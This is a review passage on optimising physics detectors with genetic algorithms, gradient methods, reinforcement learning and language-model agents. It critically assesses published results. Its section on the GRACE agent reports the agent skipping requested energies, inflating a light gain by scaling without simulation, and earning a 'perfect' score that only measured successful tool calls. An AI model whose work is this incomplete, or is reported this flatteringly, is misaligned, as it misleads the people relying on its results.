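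The Askaryan Radio Array (ARA), near the South Pole, searches for these pulses with antennas in holes 15 centimetres wide. A pulse covers a broad range of frequencies, but radio noise from the galaxy masks the part below about 100 MHz. At 100 MHz the wavelength in air is 3 metres, so a hole has room for a suitably long antenna but not a wide one. The antenna has to respond across the whole range, pick up pulses from the likely directions and pass their power to the cable without reflecting much of it.

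ARA's antenna for vertically polarised waves, the baseline design here, is a pair of roughly conical wire cages with their narrow ends facing each other. It is 13.9 centimetres wide. Cables from deeper antennas have to pass through some of these antennas. According to *Askaryan Radio Array* (2024), an antenna with four such cables reflects significantly more power than an otherwise identical one with none.

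### How a genetic algorithm works

The GENETIS project (Genetically Evolving Neutrino Telescopes) began with a simplified version of the ARA antenna, made of two solid-sided cones that could differ from each other. Its algorithm follows the usual steps, with one exception:

1. Encode each shape as a list of numbers, called genes. Here there are six: the length, inner radius and opening angle of each cone. The program rejects any antenna too wide for the hole.
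2. Simulate how each antenna responds to radio waves. GENETIS used 60 frequencies between 100 and 1,000 MHz and directions 5 degrees apart.
3. Score each antenna by the neutrinos that ARA would detect with it.
4. Select parents, favouring high scores. In *roulette* selection, an antenna's chance is proportional to its score. In a *tournament*, the program draws a few antennas at random and takes the best.
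5. Recombine the parents. For each gene, the child takes the value of one parent or the other at random, which is called *crossover*.
6. Mutate some genes by changing them slightly at random. The first GENETIS search left this step out and instead added entirely new random antennas to every generation.

The program then repeats steps 2 to 6 with the new generation.

In an invented example, three genes vary and the first generation has four antennas, A to D. Their scores add up to 16, so roulette selection picks B, which scored 4.8, 30% of the time and C 20% of the time. A tournament between two antennas is stricter, because B wins every tournament it enters and C always loses.

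| Antenna | Top length | Bottom length | Bottom angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 cm | 60 cm | 4° | 4.0 |
| B | 90 cm | 50 cm | 2° | 4.8 |
| C | 120 cm | 40 cm | 8° | 3.2 |
| D | 80 cm | 100 cm | 3° | 4.0 |
| E: lengths from B, angle from A | 90 cm | 50 cm | 4° | 5.1 |
| F: lengths from A, angle from B | 60 cm | 60 cm | 2° | 3.9 |
| G: D with a mutated bottom length | 80 cm | 70 cm | 3° | 4.4 |
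| H: copy of B | 90 cm | 50 cm | 2° | 4.8 |

The second generation, E to H, has an average score of 4.55, up from 4.0. Crossover produced both the best and the worst antenna in this generation. F will probably leave few descendants, while E's combination of genes is likely to spread.

### What GENETIS evolved

The real score is the *effective volume*:

4π × volume of ice × (neutrinos detected / neutrinos simulated)

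The factor 4π covers all directions, so the unit is cubic kilometres times steradians (km³ sr). Rolla and colleagues simulated 300,000 neutrinos for each antenna in about 85 cubic kilometres of ice. Each generation had 50 antennas and took 12 hours on a supercomputer. After 31 generations the program had tried 1,550 designs, whereas a sufficiently fine grid search would have needed more than 100 million.

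The best antenna scored 5.25, against 4.38 for ARA's. That is a 20% improvement, although the figure in the paper is 22%. With the new antenna, the simulated ARA detected about 0.49% of the neutrinos instead of 0.41%. The top cone is 90 centimetres long and almost a cylinder, while the bottom one is half as long and flares more. The antenna is only about 9 centimetres across at its widest, so the improvement did not come from using the hole's full width. Its lopsided shape makes it more sensitive to pulses from below, which arise when a neutrino coming down through the ice collides beneath the detector.

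Some of the improvement may be luck, because each score has an uncertainty of about 0.2 and the highest of 1,550 noisy scores is likely to be too high. But in a check with 100 times as many neutrinos, the evolved antenna still detected 14% more of them than ARA's antenna did for a range of directions near the horizontal.

Reflected power is a more serious problem. If the electrical resistance of the antenna, Zₐ, differs from that of the cable, Z₀, the fraction of power reflected is Γ², where Γ = (Zₐ − Z₀)/(Zₐ + Z₀). A 100-ohm antenna on a 50-ohm cable has Γ = 1/3 and loses a ninth of its power. The search did not account for this loss. When Rolla and colleagues included it, along with a simple circuit to reduce it, the best antenna's score dropped from 5.25 to 4.00. Four other evolved antennas stayed above ARA's 4.38, but ARA's score did not include reflection losses, so the comparison was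 unfair to the evolved antennas. The 20% advantage therefore applies to idealised antennas, and the advantage for working ones could be larger or smaller.

### More freedom, and the missing prototype

The first search tuned six parameters, or genes, of an antenna made of two cones. *Using Genetic Algorithms to Optimize Antenna Designs for Improved Sensitivity* (Machtay, Rolla and Patton, 2023) describes a version in which the sides of the cones could curve inwards or outwards.

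Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) then searched for antenna layouts in *Designing Optimized Antennas for Science Applications Using Evolutionary Algorithms*. Their program builds an antenna from up to seven shapes (cuboids, cylinders, cones and spheres), including a small starting cube that holds the electrical connection. A mutation can add a shape, remove one, replace it or attach it to a different side, and crossover can swap whole branches between two antennas. The program compares new random antennas mainly with others of similar age, so that older, more refined ones do not eliminate them at once.

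After about 10,000 designs, the best antenna scored 5.61 ± 0.1 and outperformed ARA's. This search took reflections into account, so its result is more convincing than the first one, although the two scores are not directly comparable. Partway through, the team increased the number of simulated neutrinos and scored every antenna again to eliminate designs that had scored well by chance. The winner was a cuboid on one side of the connection and a cylinder on the other. The program had soon arrived at shapes resembling lopsided double cones, so the extra freedom mostly confirmed the kind of antenna that people had chosen for the first search.

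Building an evolved antenna has proved harder. In 2021 the team planned to 3D-print the best antenna and measure it in a laboratory. They would test a design in the ice only if it doubled ARA's sensitivity, far more than any design has achieved so far. *Experts meeting* (Amy, 2023), a set of project slides, describes a prototype in plastic and copper foil for about $10,000. To make a curved antenna easier to build, the team replaced each curved side with two straight sections. Its score fell from 5.7 to 5.1 in one attempt and 3.7 in another, and according to the slides, even the first attempt lost the benefit of the evolved shape. The team still had to simulate the antenna with its cable, circuit board and supports in place.

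GENETIS does not appear to have published measurements of a finished antenna by late 2026. ARA's own antennas have been measured, and *Sensitivity of the As-Built Askaryan Radio Array to Ultra-High Energy Neutrinos* (2026) uses their responses from an anechoic chamber, which absorbs radio reflections. Machtay and colleagues were also adapting the algorithm to horn antennas for PUEO, a balloon experiment built to detect pulses coming up out of the Antarctic ice. *The design and flight of the Payload for Ultrahigh Energy Observations (PUEO)* (2026) reports that the balloon's 96 horn antennas came from the company Toyon. Evolved antennas can work outside a simulation. Three flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites in 2006, although those were for communication.

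The group has since turned its software into a general design tool. Foreback, Weiler and colleagues (2026) used it in *ECLIPSE* to evolve single antennas with directional sensitivity roughly comparable to that expected of a pair. In August 2026, Skocelas, Weiler and colleagues used it to optimize the spacing and orientation of nine antennas in *Antenna Array Geometry Optimization Using a Genetic Algorithm*. They scored each array by its response to radio waves at a single frequency and left scoring by scientific results to later versions.

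### Where to put 6,000 water tanks

Arranging sensors is a much larger problem for the Southern Wide-field Gamma-ray Observatory (SWGO), planned for a high plateau in the Chilean Andes. A gamma ray from space starts a shower of particles in the atmosphere, and water tanks on the ground detect the Cherenkov light from the particles that reach them. Protons and other charged cosmic rays cause 1,000 to 100,000 times as many showers, but these contain more muons, which helps to distinguish them from gamma-ray showers.

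Low-energy showers spread over a small area, so tanks must be tightly packed to measure them well. The most energetic gamma rays are so rare that an array must cover a large area to detect enough of them. The SWGO collaboration drew up 13 arrangements, with between 3,805 and 8,371 tanks. All have a dense core and fewer tanks farther out. In the reference arrangement, 5,731 of the 6,589 tanks stand within 160 metres of the centre.

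In *Toward the End-To-End Optimization of the SWGO Array Layout*, Dorigo, Aehle and colleagues (2023) let a program move the tanks. The program cannot change their number or type, so this is parameter tuning, but it involves about 12,000 coordinates for 6,000 tanks. The team considers genetic algorithms infeasible at this size and uses gradients instead.

The objective adds up three quantities: how precisely the array measures the flux of gamma rays (the number arriving), their energies and their directions. Dorigo and colleagues chose weights that keep the three roughly equal in size and call this choice "totally arbitrary". *On the Utility Function of Experiments in Fundamental Science* (2025) warns that adjusting such weights during a search can unpredictably affect whether it reaches the Pareto front. An alternative objective depends on how many gamma rays the array needs to establish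 a new source at five standard deviations:

N = (25 + 20√B)/4

B is the expected number of background events. The formula gives 6.25 gamma rays with no background and 56.25 with 100 background events. Sharper measurements of energy and direction reduce the background in the sample, so this objective combines the three qualities without separate weights.

To obtain gradients, the team fitted smooth formulas to detailed shower simulations. The formulas give the density of muons and other particles at any distance from the shower's centre. In each round, the program scatters simulated showers over the ground, randomly draws the number of particles in each tank and reconstructs every shower twice, once assuming a gamma ray caused it and once assuming a proton did. It then uses the gradient to move all the tanks. To save computing time, the tanks move in blocks of 19. Each group of three blocks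 stays in an equilateral triangle, which averages out some of the noise.

Dorigo and colleagues first scored the collaboration's 13 arrangements, using the same tanks in each. The most spread-out arrangement, with 6,571 tanks over a radius of 1,200 metres, scored highest. Its score of 3,409 was about 49% more than the reference arrangement's 2,284. The program then also spread the tanks out, but it emptied the centre, the opposite of what all 13 proposals do.

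The centre is hollow because few showers land there. A core with a radius of 160 metres covers less than 2% of a circle with a radius of 1,200 metres. Tanks farther out can also record showers that fall outside the array. Dorigo and colleagues consider the hollow centre a robust result, even for low energies, though its size would depend on the energy.

The size of the gain is less certain. In a simplified test with 36 blocks and vertical showers of a single energy, three different starting arrangements, none of them a collaboration proposal, ended up with similar shapes, and their scores rose by 40% to 73%. In a run with 6,270 tanks, the array grew to about 1.8 times the reference area despite a penalty for using more land. It also became a triangle, partly because the program only generated showers within 2 kilometres of a tank, and a triangle has more ground within that distance than a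 circle of the same area. Dorigo and colleagues describe their results as demonstrations of the method. Their model assumes that the tanks detect and identify every particle above a set energy.

The simulated gamma rays had energies between 100,000 and 10 million GeV, with high energies as common as low ones, whereas real gamma rays become much rarer as the energy rises. The dense core is meant for energies from hundreds of GeV to tens of thousands of GeV. *Science Prospects for the Southern Wide-field Gamma-ray Observatory* (2025) calls the core fundamental for detecting short-lived and distant sources. The search therefore never tested the core at the energies specialists designed it for, and the geometric argument alone does not justify removing it. The 2025 design keeps the core, with tanks covering 70% of its area. The collaboration was still deciding on the outer part of the array,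 where the very energetic gamma rays in the search matter most.

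## Building a detector piece by piece with reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2026

Reinforcement learning builds each design from nothing, one component at a time, whereas the antenna searches added parts to complete designs or removed them. It uses the scores of finished designs to improve the rule that picks the next component. Shah Rukh Qasim, Patrick Owen and Nicola Serra of the University of Zurich applied it to a calorimeter and a set of tracking stations in *Physics Instrument Design with Reinforcement Learning*, dated December 2024. In a November 2026 survey of reinforcement learning across particle physics, Anzalone calls their work the method's first systematic application to instrument design.

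The three physicists had already used Bayesian optimisation on SHiP's muon shield. In their conference talk *Reinforcement Learning for Physics Instrument Design*, Serra, Owen and Qasim (2025) describe that work as successful but say it showed the limits of conventional methods in flexibility and scale. Their 2024 paper gives two examples of changes that parameter tuning would miss. In the early 2000s, the LHCb experiment at CERN removed the tracking stations at its magnet to save money, and the detector improved because particles scattered less. NA62, another CERN experiment, added a second small calorimeter downstream to help reject unwanted events. Physicists noticed the need only when the experiment was running, although a simulation could in principle have revealed it earlier.

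### Design as a sequence of choices

In reinforcement learning, a program (the *agent*) makes a series of choices and receives a number (the *reward*) that depends on the result. For detector design, the *state* is the partly built detector, and an *action* either places the next component or ends the design. The reward is normally zero until the design is finished, when a simulation scores the detector.

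The *policy* π gives the probability of each possible action in each state. Training adjusts these probabilities to raise the expected reward:

J(π) = Σ p_π(D) S(D)

D is a finished design, S(D) is its score, p_π(D) is the probability that the policy builds it, and the sum runs over all possible designs. (If positions can vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral.) The probability of a design is the product of the probabilities of the choices that led to it:

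p_π(D) = π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)

Here s_t is the state before choice t, a_t is the action chosen, and T is the number of choices.

Training uses the score-function method, which Kagan and Heinrich tested on the probabilities of random physical events in a toy particle shower. Here the probabilities are those of the program's own choices, so software can differentiate them exactly and use Geant4 unchanged.

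In an invented example, a calorimeter is 100 centimetres deep and has a material budget of 10 units. A thick sensor layer uses 3 units and a thin one uses 2. The program works from front to back.

| Choice | Depth reached and budget left | Action | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm, 10 units | Move 5 cm, place a thick layer | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 cm, 7 units | Move 10 cm, place a thick layer | 0.50 | 0 |
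| 3 | 15 cm, 4 units | Move 20 cm, place a thin layer | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 35 cm, 2 units | Move 35 cm, place a thin layer | 0.20 | −30 |

The fourth layer uses up the budget, which ends the episode. The design's energy error in simulation is 30%, so the reward is −30. The policy had a 1% chance of building this design (0.40 × 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.20). If training raises that chance to 2% and lowers the chance of a design that scores −42 by one percentage point, the expected reward rises by 0.01 × 12 = 0.12.

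Suppose the policy's designs score −36 on average. This design is 6 points better, so training makes all four choices slightly more likely, including any bad ones. The last layer may be too deep, but a single score for the whole detector can't show that. To isolate the effect of the last choice, the program has to build other designs with the same first three layers and a different fourth. With dozens of layers, this takes a great many designs.

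The Zurich physicists used an algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). One neural network supplies the action probabilities and another predicts the final reward from the current state. If a design beats the prediction, its choices become more likely. PPO limits the size of each update so that one lucky design can't change the policy drastically. With a limit of 20%, for example, there would be no further gain from raising the table's probability of 0.20 beyond 0.24 in one update. After each update, the program discards the old designs and builds new ones, which makes training simple but requires many simulations.

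The discount factor γ usually determines how much a delayed reward counts, with 1 giving it full weight. The paper gives γ as 0, but under its formula only the last choice would then receive credit for the final score. The 0 is probably a misprint for 1.

### A calorimeter with up to 50 layers

The first test was a block of uniform material in which the program placed sensor layers from front to back. For each layer it chose the distance from the previous one and one of three sensor types, which cost 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20 units. The more expensive types perform better. The budget was 6 units, enough for 50 of the cheapest layers or 30 of the most expensive, and the program received a penalty for placing two layers less than 10 millimetres apart. This is layout search because the program also decided how many layers to use.

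The uniform material made the simulation very fast. Because moving a sensor did not change the showers, the team could simulate them once in Geant4 and store every energy deposit with its position. To test a design, the program only had to collect the deposits that fell within the design's layers. This took about 0.02 seconds on a graphics processor, even though each test used 10,000 particles, plus another 50,000 for calibration.

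The objective was

S = −(1/10) × [max(0, e₅₀ − 8) + max(0, e₁₀₀ − 5) + max(0, h₅₀ − 25) + max(0, h₁₀₀ − 18)]

where e and h are the percentage energy errors for electromagnetic and hadron showers, and the subscripts give the particle's energy in GeV. A design that meets all four targets scores 0, and doing better than a target earns nothing. The team set the targets slightly beyond what they expected of a reasonable design.

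The program learned to design good calorimeters in fewer than 100,000 attempts. Its early designs left part of the budget unspent. Later ones had more layers near the front, where electromagnetic showers deposit their energy over a short distance, and mixed sensor types to fit in more layers. The team's own baseline design split the block into an electromagnetic and a hadronic section, with the same number of 0.2-millimetre layers in each.

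| Shower | Target | Error, baseline design | Error, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic, 50 GeV | 8% | 8.24 ± 0.16% | 8.15 ± 0.16% |
| Electromagnetic, 100 GeV | 5% | 5.94 ± 0.12% | 5.83 ± 0.12% |
| Hadron, 50 GeV | 25% | 34.13 ± 0.68% | 25.27 ± 0.51% |
| Hadron, 100 GeV | 18% | 24.48 ± 0.49% | 17.79 ± 0.36% |

The errors for hadrons fell by about a quarter, while those for electromagnetic showers did not change significantly. Hadrons accounted for 93% of the baseline's penalty, so the program could gain most by reducing their errors. Both hadron errors ended up almost exactly at their targets, so stricter targets might have produced a better calorimeter.

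The program's design clearly improves on this baseline, but the baseline is weak. Its 0.2-millimetre layers seem to be the most expensive type. If so, the budget allowed no more than 30 of them, while the program could buy more layers by mixing in cheaper ones, as specialists could also have done. Neither design comes close to a good hadron calorimeter. The stochastic term CALICE measured for its steel and scintillator prototype corresponds to an error of about 8% at 50 GeV, a third of the error of the program's design.

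Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, reused both 2024 design problems, which they describe as intentionally simplified. Their new calorimeter results show a similar gain, with the hadron error falling from 32.1% to 24.3% at 50 GeV and from 25.2% to 18.1% at 100 GeV.

### Tracking stations around a magnet

The second test was a spectrometer, which measures a charged particle's momentum from the angle by which a magnet bends its path. A 1-tesla magnet, 1 metre long, stood in the middle, with 10 metres on either side for tracking stations. It bends the path of a 10 GeV particle by about 30 milliradians and that of a 100 GeV particle by only about 3. For each station, the program chose a position and one of ten pixel grids, from 500 × 500 to 1,000 × 1,000. The limit of 6 million pixels allowed 24 stations with the coarsest grid or six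 with the finest.

The reconstruction needs at least three stations on each side of the magnet. A design with fewer received a reward of −400 plus 20 for each correctly placed station, up to six. Three stations before the magnet and one after it would score −320. The steps of 20 gave the program some guidance before it had built a working spectrometer. A gradient method would have had trouble because the reward stays constant as a station moves and then jumps when the program adds one.

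Working designs received the sum of two scores:

S₁₀ = −3 × [95 − min(f, 95) + max(r, 3) − 3]

S₁₀₀ = −3 × [95 − min(f, 95) + max(r, 8) − 8]

The subscripts again give the energy in GeV, r is the percentage error in momentum, and f is the efficiency, the percentage of particles whose measured momentum is between half and twice the true value. Each test simulated 120,000 events, with ten background particles in each, and took about 0.06 seconds. The reconstruction started from the correct pixel in the first station on each side, but in a real experiment it would have to identify that pixel first.

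The two baseline designs had three or four evenly spaced stations on each side.

| | Three stations per side | Four stations per side | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, 10 GeV | 89.1% | 93.7% | 100.0% |
| Momentum error, 10 GeV | 6.48% | 5.97% | 3.74% |
| Efficiency, 100 GeV | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Momentum error, 100 GeV | 13.83% | 13.15% | 7.87% |

The program's design reduced the momentum error by 37% at 10 GeV and 40% at 100 GeV compared with the better baseline. Its total score was about −2, against −28 for that baseline.

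However, evenly spaced stations are a poor choice for this task. If scattering is negligible, placing two of four stations at each end of the available space reduces the error in a track's measured direction by 25%. One of TomOpt's muon scanner baselines had already used the same idea, with panels grouped in pairs. A specialist could therefore have achieved much of the improvement at 100 GeV without a search program.

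The simulation also seems to exaggerate scattering. The formula printed in the paper multiplies the scattering angle by the atomic number of the sensor material, which is 14 for silicon, but the standard formula has no such factor. Under the standard formula, one of the 0.2-millimetre sensors should deflect a 10 GeV particle by about 0.05 milliradians, and the extra factor raises this to 0.7. The program's design has an error of 3.74% at 10 GeV, or 1.1 milliradians. Pixel size can't explain much of this, because the total error at 100 GeV is only 0.24 milliradians with the same pixels. The simulation therefore probably included the extra factor. The best designs did not always spread the stations as widely as possible, which the paper attributes to scattering, so a different arrangement might have performed best if the scattering had been realistic.

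### The case for reinforcement learning, and its price

Qasim, Owen and Serra argue that gradient methods can't make discrete choices, such as the number of components, and tend to get stuck in local minima. They add that Bayesian optimisation explores more widely but scales poorly and also needs a fixed list of parameters.

Both tests show that reinforcement learning can handle a variable number of components, but other methods can too. Kelleher and Vossen varied the number of calorimeter layers with Bayesian optimisation, and genetic algorithms can add and remove parts. The diffusion-model search by Schmidt and colleagues also chose between materials by adjusting probabilities. Reinforcement learning has a clearer advantage when a design may contain from a few to dozens of components, each with its own type and position, because the same policy can place them all.

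The argument about exploration is less certain. An untrained policy tries very different designs, which helps it avoid settling on the first decent one. But training makes the successful choices more likely, so the variety shrinks, and the program can still end up refining a mediocre kind of layout. The 2024 study compared its designs only with hand-made baselines, so it does not show that Bayesian, genetic or gradient searches would have done worse on the same problems. In a later comparison on these problems, reinforcement learning produced stronger designs than language models. Anzalone describes a search for string theory models with realistic particles in which genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning were about equally effective.

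The main drawback is the number of simulations required. Testing 100,000 calorimeters at 0.02 seconds each takes just over half an hour. If each simulation took an hour, 1,000 processors would need about four days, and if each took a day, they would need more than three months. By comparison, the Bayesian search for the dRICH needed 1,100 designs and the searches for the SHiP shield about 5,000.

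The stored showers also limited what the program could choose. It could not change the absorber's material or thickness, because each change would have altered the showers and required another Geant4 simulation. The paper criticises other methods for being unable to select materials, but its own calorimeter test left out that choice too. This is the biggest gap in the case for reinforcement learning, since the experiment was fast only because it excluded some of the decisions for which the method should be most useful.

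The paper suggests several ways to save computing time. The program could test bad designs with fewer particles, since a muon shield that lets through several of the first few hundred muons has already failed. Other algorithms can learn from old designs instead of discarding them, and a learned surrogate could replace part of the simulation.

Figalli and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2024 study, propose *temporal-difference learning* to deal with the late reward. The program predicts the final score after each choice and learns from changes in the prediction, without waiting for the finished design. In the invented episode above, suppose the predicted score is −36 after the second layer and −33 after the third. The third choice then gets credit for 3 points before any simulation has run.

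This works only if the predictions are good. In the 2024 calorimeter test, the networks received only the current depth and the budget already spent, so very different arrangements could produce the same inputs and therefore the same prediction. The paper recommends giving the networks a fuller description of the partial design, which would be especially important for temporal-difference learning.

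### One policy for many budgets

Reinforcement learning produces a policy that can make further designs, while most search methods produce only a design. Anzalone finds the method most useful when people can reuse the policy many times or need decisions too quickly for an ordinary search. One example is the trigger, the system that decides which collisions a detector records, because it needs constant adjustment. In a test on recorded CMS data, a policy trained on simulated collisions kept the background rate of one trigger within the desired range 99% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventional controller, but it recorded slightly fewer of one kind of interesting event. A collaboration usually builds its detector only once, so it has less opportunity to reuse a design policy.

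Budgets change during planning, and a reusable policy could avoid a new search each time. Zoccheddu (2026), in *Resource-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Calorimeter Design*, trained one policy to design calorimeters for a range of budgets. Each training episode starts with a randomly drawn budget, which the policy receives along with the current depth and the amount already spent. After one training run, planners can enter any budget within the range and get a design for it.

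Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues report in *Learning to Design Physics Instruments for Varying Budget with Reinforcement Learning* that the energy errors for both kinds of shower fall as the budget grows. The resulting designs show what extra money would buy, much as a Pareto front does. But more sensors should improve almost any sensible calorimeter, so a better test would be to compare the shared policy, at each budget, with a policy trained for that budget alone.

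### Detector design as a benchmark

In February 2026, Figalli and colleagues proposed detector design as a benchmark for machine learning, a standard problem on which researchers can compare methods. Like practical engineering, detector design involves long chains of decisions, strict constraints and conflicting goals. But the physics is well understood and the simulations are reliable, so researchers can generate as much data as their computing power allows. Figalli and colleagues suggested the Future Circular Collider (FCC) as the long-term test case. This proposed machine would occupy a tunnel of 90 to 100 kilometres, more than three times as long as the LHC's.

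A shared benchmark is a good idea because the studies so far are hard to compare. They use different detectors, objectives and baselines, and some of the baselines are very easy to beat. A useful benchmark would need a shared simulation, a fixed number of simulated designs for every method and a baseline that specialists had seriously tried to optimise. Researchers can already compare methods on the same score using the two Zurich problems, but these are too simple to show which method would work for a real detector. In November 2026, Anzalone still listed the lack of shared benchmarks among the open problems of reinforcement learning in particle physics.

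Figalli and colleagues also want the search to account for uncertainty. A program that maximises the average score may choose a detector that occasionally performs very badly. Suppose design A scores 90 in 95% of cases and 20 in the rest, while design B always scores 85. A has the higher average, 86.5, but B is far better in the worst 5% of cases. *Distributional* reinforcement learning models the whole range of possible scores, so people can set the program to improve the worst cases instead of the average.

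The simulation may also be wrong, for instance because it assumes perfectly aligned sensors. *Distributionally robust* reinforcement learning looks for choices that do well even in the least favourable simulation within a set distance ε of the standard one. People still have to choose ε. A value that is too small leaves out real dangers, while one that is too large reduces the detector's performance to guard against errors that will never happen. The review presents these methods as future directions and does not test them on a detector.

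Designing a whole detector would be harder still, since its trackers and calorimeters must share limited space and money and often measure the same particles. Figalli and colleagues suggest that one program could set the overall layout while another tunes the parts, or that several programs could each design one part and share a reward. Either approach would need a consistent simulation of the whole detector, which they consider the main bottleneck.

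In the survey, Anzalone points out that reinforcement learning studies have so far changed the detector while keeping the reconstruction algorithm fixed, so they can miss a detector and algorithm that work well together. Anzalone also suggests a combination that nobody appears to have tried, in which reinforcement learning picks the number and types of components and a gradient method then adjusts their exact positions and sizes.

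## Language models that propose whole detectors, 2026

A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, starts with what it learned from any textbooks and papers on detectors in that text, while a reinforcement learning policy starts with no information about detectors and has to find out by trial where sensors work well. People can describe the goal to a language model in ordinary words, and its answer can include a material or type of sensor that nobody entered as an option.

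How much of this freedom the model gets depends on the set-up, and Zoccheddu and colleagues allowed very little. They gave several models the rules of the two Zurich problems and a summary of the best designs so far, and asked for a list of positions and sensor types. Ordinary software then removed overlapping layers and cut the design down to the budget before the simulation scored it. Without this correction, most of the simulations would have been run on designs that broke the rules. The corrected designs made physical sense even though the models had no training on the task. Reinforcement learning still found better designs. Zoccheddu and colleagues suggest that language models should plan the search and leave the detailed optimisation to other methods.

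Two other studies from 2026 went further. In one, a language model ran its own detector simulations. In the other, a language model and a physicist planned a complete collider detector without simulating it.

### How GRACE works

In January 2026, Justin Hill of Columbia University and Hong Joo Ryoo of Johns Hopkins University presented *GRACE*, an agent built on a language model. Here an agent is a model that can run other programs and act on their results. The published tests used Claude Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic. GRACE works through a problem in five steps:

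1. *Reading.* The model turns a written request or a published paper into a structured description, with a goal, constraints and parameters. It also picks one of three basic shapes: a box, a cylinder or a set of towers that point at the collision.
2. *Planning.* It writes a plan of 15 to 20 steps, without a template, and sets a test of success for each step.
3. *Simulating.* Other programs turn the description into a detector geometry and send particles through it.
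4. *Checking.* A separate module compares the results with textbook physics. For example, a detector can't record more photons than the particles produced.
5. *Changing the design.* The model proposes a different material, shape or number of sensors and simulates again. If a step fails, it can retry, make a new plan or switch to a more detailed simulation.

There are four levels of simulation.

| Level | What the simulation includes | Relative cost |
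|---|---|---|
| T0 | Quick formulas for the detector's response | 1 |
| T1 | The same, with heavier reconstruction | 5 |
| T2 | Full Geant4 simulation | 50 |
| T3 | Geant4 that also follows every photon of light | 500 |

The idea is to screen designs with little computation and use Geant4 only where it is needed. The published tests hardly used this screening. They ran mostly at the two levels that need the most computation because they involved light or detailed particle showers. The model chooses a level based on its assessment of the physics the task requires, without calculating which candidates deserve more computing time. No test simulated more than four designs, whereas the Bayesian search for the dRICH simulated 1,100, so GRACE depends much more on the model's first few ideas being good.

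### Two detectors from written requests

The first request was for a calorimeter to measure electrons between 0.5 and 10 GeV. The agent simulated solid blocks of three crystals, each 20 radiation lengths deep, and chose lead tungstate. It then divided the block into towers pointing at the collision.

| Design | Energy error at 0.5 GeV | At 2 GeV | At 5 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bismuth germanate block | 2.63% | 2.17% | 2.20% |
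| Caesium iodide block | 3.12% | 1.95% | 1.35% |
| Lead tungstate block | 3.30% | 1.49% | 0.95% |
| Lead tungstate towers | 1.68% | 1.16% | 1.31% |

Hill and Ryoo report that the towers reduced the average error by 38.7%, from 2.26% to 1.38%. But the three values for the lead tungstate block average 1.91%, so the reduction is only about 28%, and at 5 GeV the towers are worse than the block. The agent also skipped the 10 GeV electrons specified in the request.

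Hill and Ryoo point out that the agent arrived at the same design as CMS, which uses lead tungstate crystals in pointing towers. However, the request described the CMS calorimeter as a real-world example, including its crystal and shape, so the match shows very little about the agent's ability to design.

The second request was for a detector that identifies muons by stopping other particles, mainly pions, in iron. Thickening each of the four iron layers from 20 to 30 centimetres raised the pion rejection factor from 1.72 to 12.75. An increase is expected, because more iron should stop more pions, but some of the numbers behind the comparison can't be right. In the thinner design, the energy a muon deposits rises exactly tenfold, from 62.29 to 622.90 MeV, between muon energies of 5 and 50 GeV. A muon's energy loss in a fixed thickness of iron should rise only slightly over that range. A cylindrical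 version recorded about a hundredth of the energy of the other designs, which Hill and Ryoo attribute to differences in how the agent built the geometry. The agent noted odd results but ran no further simulations to explain them.

The agent got a perfect benchmark score on these two tests because all 42 of its calls to other programs succeeded. That score measures whether the software ran, not whether the physics was right or the detector good. Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, list invented numbers and errors in spatial reasoning among the known weaknesses of language models. They recommend tracing every number to code that ran and having a second agent check the results without seeing the first one's reasoning. Checks like these might have caught the wrong average and the tenfold rise.

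### Two existing experiments

Hill and Ryoo then tested GRACE on two real detectors filled with liquid argon, which gives off light when a particle deposits energy in it. DarkSide-50 searched for dark matter, and ProtoDUNE-SP was a prototype for the neutrino experiment DUNE. For each detector, they gave the agent a published paper and told it to extract the design, ignore the measured performance and propose improvements based on its own simulation. The table gives the light signal in photoelectrons, the electrons that light releases in a sensor.

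| | DarkSide-50 | ProtoDUNE-SP |
|---|---|---|
| Measured signal per MeV | about 8,000 | 1.9 |
| Signal per MeV in the agent's starting design | 1,479 | 653 |
| Light sensors in the starting design | 75 | 75 |
| Proposal | 100 sensors | 100 sensors, or 90 placed towards corners and edges |
| Reported gain | 205% more light at 5 MeV | 33% more light, or a response over 15% more even |
| Source of the gain | Simulation | Scaling, without a new simulation |

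Neither starting design is close enough to the real detector to serve as a baseline. DarkSide-50 had 38 light sensors, about half as many as the simulation. ProtoDUNE-SP tested several kinds of light guide and light trap, and the simulated version collected over 300 times as much light as the real one.

The tripling of the light in DarkSide-50 is also doubtful. A deposit of 5 MeV in liquid argon produces about 200,000 photons. The starting design detected 3.7% of them, close to the 4.1% of the surface its sensors covered. The new design detected 11%, although its sensors covered only 5.4% of the surface. Hill and Ryoo advise caution because the gain was much smaller at the low energies that matter for dark matter. Sensors should catch roughly the same share of the light at any energy, so a gain that varies this much with energy suggests an error in the simulation or analysis.

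For ProtoDUNE-SP, the agent got 33% more light by multiplying the simulated signal by 100/75, the factor by which the number of sensors increased. Hill and Ryoo treat the equal percentage increases in sensors and light as a sign that the detector had been short of sensor area. That reasoning is circular, because the calculation assumed that light grows in proportion to the number of sensors.

The agent completed all 16 planned steps for DarkSide-50. For ProtoDUNE-SP, the paper reports that all ten program calls succeeded, but it gives two different figures for completed steps, 15 out of 15 and 10 out of 15.

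### Design ability or recall?

The main claim for GRACE is that its proposals agree with upgrades that the real collaborations made or planned. Hill and Ryoo judged this themselves by comparing the proposals with published plans, without a scoring rule or outside judges. They acknowledge that they did not look for cases where the proposals and the real upgrades differed.

The agent's proposals agree with the actual designs in general direction. DarkSide-20k, the successor to DarkSide-50, will have more than 8,200 modules of silicon light sensors covering 21 square metres, and the agent also proposed more coverage. But the agent kept the older glass vacuum tubes, although the switch to silicon was central to the upgrade. DUNE chose an improved light trap and studied adding xenon to the argon to reduce light scattering, but the agent suggested neither.

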